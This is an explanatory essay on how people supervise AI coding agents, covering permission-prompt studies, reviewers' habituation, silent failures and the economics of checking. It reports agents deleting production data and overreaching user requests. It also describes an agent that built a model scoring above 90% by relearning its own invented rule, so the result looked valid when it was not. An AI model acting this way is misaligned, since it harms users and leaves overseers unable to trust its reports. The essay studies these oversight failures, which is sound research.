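Small samples can also make people trust a good agent too little. The same agent has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in its first five runs, and a developer who sees one failure might conclude it fails a fifth of the time. Yin and colleagues warn in particular about people wrongly distrusting an accurate system because it happened to start badly.

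### Fluent answers

A supervisor also judges an agent by how its work reads. A colleague who explains a database migration fluently has probably done one before, so fluency is a reasonable, if imperfect, sign of competence. It is a much worse sign in a language model, which can write just as fluently about a migration it got wrong. The agent's closing summary may look just as professional when the foreign-currency invoices are missing.

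Marcoccia and colleagues interpret their results this way. They use the word "epistemia" for the tendency to accept an AI's output without verifying it because it sounds plausible and coherent. They also point out that a search engine might show conflicting sources, which could make a person pause, while an AI gives one definite answer.

Their experiments don't establish that fluency was the cause. They compared people who could get an answer with people who couldn't, and did not compare fluent answers with clumsy ones, so people might have followed a badly written answer just as often. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that people may instead have trusted the AI, or felt they had less to lose by committing themselves when an answer was available.

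### Does knowing that machines don't tire raise trust?

People may trust an agent partly because they know it doesn't get tired. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls a more general form of this idea the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb by which people assume that work is accurate, objective and unbiased because a machine did it. Tirelessness could well be another quality that people count in a machine's favor in this way.

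The machine heuristic and the perfect automation schema are closely related. The heuristic explains why people might trust a machine before they know anything about it. The schema also predicts that trust will fall sharply when the machine makes a visible mistake, because people expected it to make none. If people don't see an agent's mistakes, this drop doesn't happen and their initial trust can persist.

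Yin and colleagues describe work by Logg and others in which people trusted predictions about music and romantic matches more when they thought the predictions came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. The effect was weaker when people could choose between the algorithm's prediction and their own. In another experiment, people preferred human recommendations about which jokes others would find funny, even though the algorithm's were better, so people don't seem to favor algorithms for every kind of task.

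None of the experiments described here isolates tirelessness, so the idea that it raises trust by itself is plausible but unproven. If people trust a prediction more because an algorithm made it, they may be thinking of its speed, its lack of bias or the amount of data behind it. To test tirelessness, researchers would have to show all participants the same work by the same machine and tell only some of them that its performance doesn't fall over the day. They could then see whether those participants checked the work less, and whether the difference was larger for work from late in the day.

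If people do believe that an agent never tires, they are right. They go wrong only if they infer that its work can't get worse over a long task, or that it rarely makes mistakes. An agent that never tires can still have a constant error rate of 5%.

### How actual reliability works through perception

Perceived reliability depends partly on actual reliability. When an agent makes fewer mistakes, its supervisor usually sees fewer, believes it is more reliable and checks it less. An experiment that changes only the agent's description shows that belief can affect people without any change in the agent. The agent's record still matters in ordinary work, where it is one of the main things people base their beliefs on.

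The connection between perceived and actual reliability weakens as agents improve. Balfe and colleagues describe "faith" as the part of trust that becomes important when automation is more competent than its operator, who can then no longer evaluate its work. A developer who writes worse migrations than her agent may overlook mistakes that a more skilled developer could find, so she has to depend more on the agent's reputation, a benchmark score or the tone of its summary. She could then overestimate or underestimate the agent's reliability, and she has fewer ways to find out which.

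Over-trust depends on both, because it is the gap between perceived and actual reliability. Suppose a new version of the agent cuts its error rate from 5% to 2%, and the developer relaxes and notices only 10% of its errors instead of 40%. If she judges the error rate by the errors she notices, she used to expect 20 errors in 1,000 tasks when there were 50, and now she expects 2 when there are 20. The improvement has helped her, because unexpected errors have fallen from 30 to 18, but she now underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten instead of two and a half.

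Researchers could measure how much of the effect depends on perception by improving an agent in two separate ways, removing errors that supervisors can see and removing errors they can't. If supervisors checked less only in the first case, actual reliability would be affecting them through perceived reliability. If they also checked less in the second, it would be affecting them in some other way, as it may have in the colour experiments.

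## What happens when people supervise today's AI agents?

People who supervise today's AI agents often approve harmful actions and miss mistakes in finished work, and they tend to feel confident when they do. In a study published in August 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, and they did worse after answering many prompts. The decline fits the argument about tireless agents, but we can't tell from the study whether trust caused it.

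### One dangerous command

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each action. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated checker would review actions instead, and described an experiment comparing the checker with people.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

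The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, and the checker blocked 937 (89%). The checker blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that the checker allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than the checker alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate did not change with session length.

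This finding of steadiness applies only to the checker, which decides whether to let an action through. The working agent carries out long tasks, in which an early mistake can spoil later steps. The experiment also used planted commands, so it doesn't show how often Claude Code proposes something dangerous, or whether it does so more often after hours of work.

The decline accounts for few of the misses, so a remedy that only kept people as alert as they were at the start would have left nearly all of the misses in place. If all the testers had done as well as those who met the command early, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and they would still have approved 874 instead of 910.

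### How far the result carries

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in the post announcing it as the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live billing system. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, or more eager to finish the job.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compared people who saw it early with others who saw it late, rather than tracking how each person's performance changed. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing the command, some of the difference between the groups could come from the kind of people in each. Random timing would prevent this, but Anthropic doesn't describe how the timing was set or how many testers were in the late group.

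The comparison with the checker also lacks a false-alarm rate. A checker that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. To compare people and the checker fairly, we would need to know how many harmless commands each stopped.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. But users chose how to supervise the agent, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

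No independent team appears to have repeated the tester study. The closest comparison is an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where people did much better. The 113 participants had no professional software background. They supervised 18 actions in a simulated day, such as sending messages and spending money, and 7 of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

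Some participants approved every action themselves, some had an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance about what to allow, refuse or ask about. Yan's figures imply that the people who approved each action stopped about 60% of the overreach, the automated reviewer about 54%, and the people who wrote rules about 40%.

People may have done better here because more than a third of the actions overreached, which gave them good reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, and people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Yan's participants also had far fewer prompts to answer and had practised on two examples of each kind of action. The 13.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how well people supervise agents in general, and an automated reviewer won't always beat them by a wide margin.

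### Tired, used to it, or reassured

There are at least three explanations for why people stop fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

The first is tiredness. Answering prompts is partly a monitoring task, so the vigilance decrement could make people worse at it.

Another is habit. After 50 similar prompts, a person can start clicking "allow" automatically, before taking in what the prompt says. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. Even a developer who is alert and distrusts the agent could have this habit.

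The third is trust learned from harmless prompts. Each safe command is slight evidence that the next one will be safe too. For someone who starts with no idea of the risk, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next command is dangerous as 1/(n + 2) after n harmless ones. That is 1 in 7 after five prompts and 1 in 52 after fifty. Real users start with some idea of the risk, but their estimates would also fall with each harmless prompt.

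Only the third explanation involves trust, and that trust may be accurate. Dangerous commands were rare in the study, so a tester who thought the next command was almost certainly safe was right. Whether she should have kept reading depends on how much harm a rare dangerous command could do.

We can't tell from a log of approvals why people approved an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions by software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

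An experiment could separate them by giving everyone 50 harmless prompts, changing one thing for each group, and then showing the dangerous command. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Change after 50 harmless prompts | Tiredness | Habit | Learned trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour's rest | Detection recovers | Little change | No change |
| Prompts with a new layout and wording | Little change | Detection recovers | No change |
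| Same prompts, but from a new agent that people are told is untested | Little change | Little change | Detection recovers |

A comparison group would carry on. Another group could do an hour of equally tiring work before its first prompt. If tiredness is the cause, that group should do badly from the start, before it can form a habit or learn anything about the agent.

The predictions overlap somewhat, because a new layout might make a tired person more alert and a rest might weaken a habit. So the researchers should compare results across all the groups and ask people how likely they think a dangerous command is. They should also count refusals of harmless commands, since people told that an agent is untested may refuse more commands of every kind.

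Such an experiment is feasible. The researchers would need about 105 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a full recovery from 5% to 17%, and about 320 per group to have the same chance of detecting a recovery half that size.

The existing evidence is only suggestive. In Yan's experiment, people who had written rules answered about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they let more overreach through. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Fewer prompts evidently did not make them more careful. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't isolate the reason.

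### Prompts that show too little

None of the three explanations accounts for testers missing 83% of dangerous commands early on. Some people probably never saw the prompts as something to read. In ordinary use, the prompts may also contain too little information.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

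A supervisor who can't tell what a command does may approve it because refusing would stop the work. Even if she is rested, attentive and suspicious, she may be unable to decide well. This problem matters less in Anthropic's experiment if the commands were as clearly dangerous as the company describes, but many real commands are less clearly dangerous.

### Commands approved, plans rejected

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were harmful. A reviewer who refuses 3% of commands might stop all of the harmful ones or none of them.

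The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they don't accept everything it proposes. But a user may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done another way, whereas the main question about a command is usually whether it will do damage.

Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that products tend to show users the most information about plans and file changes, and the least about individual commands, which often appear as one line of raw text.

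People also seem to care more about plans than about how they are carried out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it. A developer might argue with the agent over whether to migrate the invoices in one batch or several, then approve the resulting commands with little checking. This division of labour is sensible if the dangerous mistakes are in the plan, but not if a good plan leads to a bad command.

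Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

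Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

If experience makes people complacent, experienced users should approve more and intervene less. They do use automatic approval more, but they also interrupt more often, which doesn't fit, at least at first sight. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and watch for moments when they need to step in. By this account, they may supervise better than someone who reads every prompt.

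Interruptions are an imperfect sign of good supervision, though. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, she can stop the agent midway only by interrupting. If a turn contained three prompts and people refused 3% of prompts independently, they would refuse at least one in about 9% of turns, which is as often as experienced users interrupt. The rise in interruptions could therefore be replacing refusals, and people might even stop the agent less often overall.

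Many interruptions are also unrelated to mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% applies equally to all users, interruptions to guide or correct the agent rise from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%.

The figures also don't follow the same people over time. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily probably liked it from the start, and those who distrusted it may have left. Some users may also have changed the settings only because the default, approving each action, annoyed them.

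Some of Anthropic's other data supports selective supervision. In sessions by people who seemed to be experts in the subject, the agent took about 12 actions per prompt, compared with 5 in novices' sessions. The experts' sessions were also about twice as likely to end in a verified success, such as code that passed its tests. People who know their subject can apparently delegate more to an agent and get better results.

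But Claude rated the users' expertise from transcripts, partly by what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so people who supervised well were more likely to count as experts. A passing test suite is also weak evidence when failures are silent.

To tell whether people are complacent or supervising selectively, we would need to know what share of the agent's errors they stop. An experienced developer who interrupts in 9% of turns is supervising well if those are the turns where the agent goes wrong, but not if they are mostly turns where it is slow.

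### Reviewers on GitHub

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence from outside the companies that sell agents. It examined 11,429 reviews of public code by 400 people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each person had reviewed at least ten changes proposed by agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin.

Reviewers approved the proposed change in 30.1% of the first half of their reviews and 36.8% of the second half. Across all reviews, sorted by the reviewer's experience at the time, comments on the code fell 22%, from about 1.01 per review in the tenth with the least experience to 0.79 in the tenth with the most. The typical wait between a proposed change and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because of a growing backlog and not because people read more slowly.

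Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned how much to trust the agents, they had too much work, or they approved by habit. They favour habit, combined with a growing workload, arguing that reviewers whose trust was accurate would approve more but inspect just as closely. That doesn't follow, because someone who correctly learns that an agent makes fewer mistakes than she thought has a good reason to inspect its work less. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer who reads a good change carefully may have nothing to add.

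Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects, which shows that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But approvals would also diverge if the agents got better and people didn't. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved, and all four main agents received updates during the period.

Approvals rose with the number of agent changes a person had reviewed, but hardly at all with the calendar date. This is better evidence against the explanation that the agents improved. Still, reviewers may have learned which jobs to give an agent, in which case the changes they saw would have been better.

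### Confident about the wrong answer

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting the mistakes themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automated check, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent failure, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

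Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent failures that the researchers could score. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 failures they missed or left unrepaired. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the mistake.

In one task, similar to the developer's billing example, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to check its own work and still miss the mistake. She could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the balance wouldn't be zero.

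The researchers traced what people had done in each of the 43 unresolved cases:

- In 6, they relied on the automated check alone.
- In 23, they checked further, but only in a general way, for example by running the example again.
- In 5, they tested a sensible risk that wasn't the one that mattered.
- In 5, they produced output that revealed the mistake but didn't recognise it.
- In 4, they recognised the mistake but didn't manage to fix it.

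Very few people, then, accepted the agent's work without checking it. Most made some effort to check but stopped too soon or looked in the wrong place. Some of this may be complacency, because running the same example twice takes little thought. But too much trust doesn't easily explain the mistakes in the last three groups, since those people had looked for specific problems.

People who resolved a silent failure spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for the rest. They also spent more of that time not typing (62%, compared with about 43%). Careful reading can look like inactivity in a log, and someone who sends prompts and runs tests in quick succession may achieve nothing.

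### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure revives people's scrutiny of the agent only briefly, and that a single success can be enough to undo the effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent failures that came in the task right after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

The second result comes from only six people. They resolved roughly four in ten silent failures when they had not yet seen a visible failure in that round. If the effect of a visible failure simply wore off, their success rate should have returned to about that level, but it fell to 9%. The tasks also differed in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The result remained significant after an adjustment for difficulty, but with so few people it could still be largely chance.

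Feedback seems to have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They resolved 28% of silent failures before the feedback and 51% afterwards, though practice may also have helped. They were no more likely to check the agent's work in the second round, but their checks were more often relevant and they understood the results better.

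This is the opposite of what happened to Anthropic's testers, who did worse as they went on. The programmers worked on a few varied tasks and learned the results, while the testers answered dozens of prompts without finding out when they had approved a dangerous one. Performance doesn't have to fall over a session if people learn about their mistakes.

### Skill and experience

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent failures. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill, so the exact figures are uncertain.

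Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is evidence against the idea that frequent users naturally become good at selective supervision, although a study of 36 people could miss a modest benefit. One possible reason is that a developer learns little from failures she never notices, whereas years of writing code have taught her how refunds go wrong.

### Finished work that nobody understands

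People also supervise agents on work outside their own field. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to work with a coding agent on a task the company had used to hire data scientists. The participants included designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists.

They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions mentioned that the data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent would make up a rule that used facts such as working patterns to decide who counted as leaving, then train a model to predict the rule's answers from the same facts. The model scored above 90% because it had relearned the agent's rule, so the score did not show whether it could predict which real employees would leave.

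Fifteen people submitted a trained model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the 11 people noticed it, including four who described themselves as experts. Two participants finished the whole task and asked agents to check the work, but their models still had the flaw.

Ma and colleagues found that people who stayed more involved finished less of the task (a correlation of −0.59) but understood the result better (0.73). Their abstract also links heavier delegation to a greater risk of an invalid solution, but the evidence for this is weaker, as they report no significant link between delegation and validity. People who handed the coding to the agent averaged 52% for validity and people who steered it themselves averaged 62%, a small gap in a study of this size.

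People who were more willing to trust and delegate to AI before the session were much more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68). But their work was no more complete or valid, and confidence was again a poor indicator of quality.

People were also poor judges of how closely they supervised. Before the session, they rated how much control they usually kept when working with an agent, and the researchers later rated how much they kept during the session. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had claimed, and none were more involved. The task was unfamiliar, so their claims may have been more accurate for their normal work. Still, asking supervisors whether they check an agent's output is a weak way to find out.

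Trust in an agent can't explain all of these misses. Ma and colleagues also had the participants review a flawed analysis without AI. About 70% noticed that it had wrongly left out some employees, an error they could find by reading the text. The analysis also explained what a negative relationship between two variables would mean, although its numbers showed almost no relationship. None of the 20 participants caught this error, which required comparing the text with the numbers.

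## When is it right to check a better agent less?

It is right to check an agent less when the losses a check prevents on average don't justify the time or money it takes. Each check prevents less loss as an agent's errors become rarer, so a supervisor may be right to check a better agent less.

### Moray's objection

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, used this point to criticise research on complacency. In *Attention and complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that researchers can't call an operator complacent until they have worked out how often an ideal operator would check the instruments. An operator with several instruments has to divide her time among them, and she will miss some failures even if she divides it perfectly. Moray (2003) later called people "complacent" if they check less often than the ideal, "sceptical" if they check more often,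 and "eutactic" if they match it.

The objection is also about who is to blame for complacency. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on how accident investigators use the word, quotes Moray and Inagaki's view that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". A developer who gets a hundred approval prompts in an afternoon could reasonably blame the design too.

One reply is to calculate the ideal way to monitor and compare people's behaviour with it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In earlier data, the model assigned a higher penalty to the monitoring of people with constant, highly reliable automation, so they were apparently not just saving effort sensibly.

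The best strategy in that model is the same however reliable the automation is. This makes sense if glancing at a gauge takes almost no time, because looking is then worthwhile whether errors are common or rare. Reading an agent's code takes much longer, so the agent's error rate should matter more.

Another reply is that the ideal amount of checking depends on how often the agent fails, which the supervisor may not know. Her estimate will tend to be too low if she misses its silent failures, so she can do the best thing given what she believes and still check far too little. The Aerossurance article describes a similar distinction made by Gemma Innes-Jones, who would drop the word "complacency" and ask whether a person failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it.

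### A rule for checking

A simple version of the ideal is to check a piece of work when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the work contains an error, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss the error would cause, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes $2 of a developer's time and catches 80% of errors, and each error costs her company $500. Checking is worthwhile if the agent's error rate is above 2 / (0.8 × 500), or 0.5%. If the agent gets 2% of its tasks wrong, each check prevents $8 of losses on average. A developer who believes the error rate is 0.2% values the same check at $0.80 and skips it. Over 1,000 tasks, she saves $2,000 of checking, but her company loses an average of $8,000 that the checks would have prevented.

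Suppose a new version of the agent gets only 0.3% of tasks wrong. Checking all 1,000 tasks would still cost $2,000 but would prevent only $1,200 of losses, so she should stop checking. About three errors will then get through, and an investigator who saw only those errors might wrongly call her complacent.

Over-trust doesn't always lead to a bad decision, either. If she believes the new version gets 0.03% wrong, she underestimates its error rate by a factor of ten, as she did before. But she would be right to skip the checks even if she knew the true rate. Over-trust leads her to the wrong decision only when the threshold for checking lies between the error rate she believes and the true one.

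The value of a check depends as much on the share of errors it catches as on the agent's error rate. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If the developer's $2 check caught only that share of errors, it would prevent an average of $1.36 in losses at a 2% error rate, so she would do better to check more carefully or not at all.

Small differences in skill can therefore produce large differences in behaviour. At a 1% error rate, the $2 check is worthwhile only if it catches more than 40% of errors. A supervisor who would catch 41% should check everything and will let through about 6 errors per 1,000 tasks, while one who would catch 39% should check nothing and will let through all 10. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that such jumps also occur in a fuller model, where workers choose whether to delegate and how hard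 to verify.

### Different rates for different tasks

When an agent's error rate varies between types of task, using the average to decide what to check can lead to the wrong choice. In the earlier example, an agent made 4 errors on 950 routine tasks and 6 on 50 unusual ones. Its overall error rate of 1% is above the 0.5% threshold, which suggests checking everything. That would cost $2,000 and prevent $4,000 of losses. But the error rate on routine tasks is only 0.42%, so checking them costs more than it saves. Checking only the 50 unusual tasks costs $100 and prevents $2,400 of losses, which leaves the company $300 better off than checking everything.

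*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that work through a case step by step. Its formula adds up the cost of the agent's decisions, the extra cost of each decision passed to a person, and a penalty for each error the agent makes alone. If passing a decision to a person doesn't change what happens later, the total is lowest when the agent passes on a decision whenever its chance of error exceeds the extra cost divided by the penalty. But the formula has no penalty for the person's own errors, so it overstates the value of human review.

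### Large, permanent and shared losses

The developer's hundredth command deleted a folder. If the folder holds temporary files that would cost $5 to lose, her $2 check is worthwhile only when the command has more than a 50% chance of being wrong. If it holds the only copy of last year's invoices, which would cost $50,000 to lose, the threshold is 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. She can't tell which threshold applies without looking at the folder's contents.

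For a loss of $5 million, the threshold is one in two million. She would need about six million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent fails less often than that. A supervisor is unlikely to have such a record, so experience can't justify skipping the check.

The rule also depends on gains and losses averaging out over many tasks. If one bad error would bankrupt a company, the company can't make up the loss on later tasks, so it should be willing to pay more than the expected loss for a check, much as people do for fire insurance.

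An agent needs more checking when its mistakes could cause permanent losses, because nobody can limit the damage afterward. A developer may find and correct a miscalculated bill a week later, but can't restore a file once the agent has deleted the only copy.

A clean record is an especially poor guide here. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015, when a team of track workers walked back from their work site after lunch without having the trains stopped. They had done the same safely earlier that day and assumed it would be safe again. Even a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident would be unacceptable, and one safe walk is almost no evidence that the risk is lower than that.

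*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents' errors might be more correlated than people's. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each does one task with a 1% chance of an error that costs $500. If the errors are independent, about 10 copies fail and the company loses about $5,000. If the errors all come from one shared fault, the company has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $500,000.

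The average loss is $5,000 in both cases, but the shared fault usually does all its damage without warning. The shared fault also makes an early check far more valuable. If the developer tests one copy before the others start, and the test has an 80% chance of exposing the fault, testing prevents $4,000 of losses on average. A few careful tests beforehand would probably serve her better than a quick look at each of the 1,000 results.

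### What people learn by checking

The rule leaves out what a supervisor learns from a check. If the developer skips checks because she believes the error rate is 0.2%, she may never find out that it is 2%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't explore enough. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even when following the rule would mean skipping it.

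Checking may also keep a supervisor's own skills alive. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant:

h = γ / (φπ + γ).

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures, and γ is how fast their skill fades when they aren't engaged. If φ is ten times γ, people must work on half the cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 91% when it fails 1% of the time. For radiology, *The Institutional Window* puts the share at more than nine in ten.

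A radiology department would lose most of the benefit of its AI if its radiologists had to read nine in ten scans without it. The exact share is doubtful, though, because the formula assumes that people learn only from cases where the AI fails. Radiologists presumably also learn something from reading scans alone that the AI would have read correctly. *The Institutional Window* argues that people must still do more themselves as the AI improves, unless they learn exactly as much from checking a correct result as from diagnosing a failure.

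### The contracting paradox

So far the developer and her company have had the same interests. But suppose an error costs the company $500 and causes her only $50 worth of trouble. A $2 check is worthwhile for the company when the agent's error rate is above 0.5%, but for her only when it is above 5%. She will skip checks on an agent with a 2% error rate even if she knows the rate exactly. So the company gets too little checking even though she doesn't over-trust the agent.

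The company could pay her for getting things right, but this gets more expensive as the agent improves. Bastani and Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by Wharton, their business school, people have to spend effort reviewing work that is almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep them reviewing it rises sharply.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general model that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. An AI makes an error with probability p. A worker chooses an effort e, which costs her c(e) and gives her a chance q(e) of catching the error. The final result is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If the company pays R for each correct result, the worker raises her effort until

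R × p × q′(e) = c′(e).

The left side is the expected pay she gains from a little more effort, and the right side is the burden of that extra effort. If p halves, R must double to keep her effort the same.

Paying only for a random sample of results doesn't solve the problem either. A bonus based on her overall accuracy may cost less, but Yin, Su and Li prove that if pay depends only on how many results are correct, the amount needed still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

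An example shows when this hurts the company. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the worker values at $2 and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs the company $50,000. If the agent's result is wrong with probability p, she will check only if the bonus for a correct result is at least $2 / (0.8p). The last two columns give the average loss from the remaining errors plus any bonus.

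| Agent's error rate | Bonus needed per correct task | Company's cost per task with checking | Company's cost per task without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $125 | $325 | $1,000 |
| 0.8% | $313 | $392 | $400 |
| 0.5% | $500 | $550 | $250 |
| 0.2% | $1,250 | $1,270 | $100 |

With the 2% agent, the company's cheapest option is to pay for checking, at $325 per task. With the 0.8% agent, its cheapest option costs $392, so the better agent leaves it worse off. With the 0.2% agent, its cheapest option is to give up checking, even though each check would prevent $80 of losses for $2 of effort. The company is then better off than with the 2% agent and a careful supervisor. As in Dell'Acqua's model of the recruiter, a better agent does harm only over a middle range of quality.

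The table probably overstates the problem for most companies, because it counts the whole bonus as an extra cost. A company that already pays its developer $200 per task could make part of that pay depend on accuracy. She may also care about her reputation or doing the job well, although Wharton warns that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when an AI rarely fails.

The model also excludes fines, because pay can't fall below zero. If the developer were fined $125 for each error she missed, she would check the 2% agent carefully for about $2.50 per task. But the fine needed also grows as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.02%, it would be $12,500, which few employees would accept.

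The workers in the model know the agent's true error rate, but real workers act on their own estimate of it. If the developer thinks an agent errs 0.2% of the time when it actually errs 2% of the time, the company must offer her $1,250 instead of $125.

Yin, Su and Li propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying workers for finding them. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the worker earns a little over $50 for each one she corrects, a careful check earns her, on average, slightly more than the $2 it costs, however reliable the agent is. Their experiments assume that workers respond to incentives this way, so they don't show that real workers would. Planted errors also can make checking worthwhile only for the worker. If real errors are so rare or cost the company so little that a check isn't worth $2 to it, the company shouldn't pay for one.

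Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* says companies may instead put off adopting better AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, since people can then check only where it is likely to fail. Cachon adds that making inspection faster or easier will help. In the example, halving the effort of a check would also halve the bonus.

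### Trusting a better system too little

People can also check or overrule a good system too much. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) call it "algorithm aversion" when people turn away from a better algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In their experiments, people chose whether to stake their pay on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

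Checking too much usually costs the developer less than checking too little, because an unnecessary check wastes at most the price of the check, while a missed error can cost far more. If she sees the 0.3% agent crash and starts checking everything, she spends $2,000 per 1,000 tasks to prevent $1,200 of losses, a waste of $800. When she wrongly skipped checks on the 2% agent, she cost the company a net $6,000.

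Overruling a system that is right can be much worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Their own experiment measured both kinds of mistake. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

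On the easier images, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were 18.2% and 8.3%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training, while the description made almost no difference to how often the public switched.

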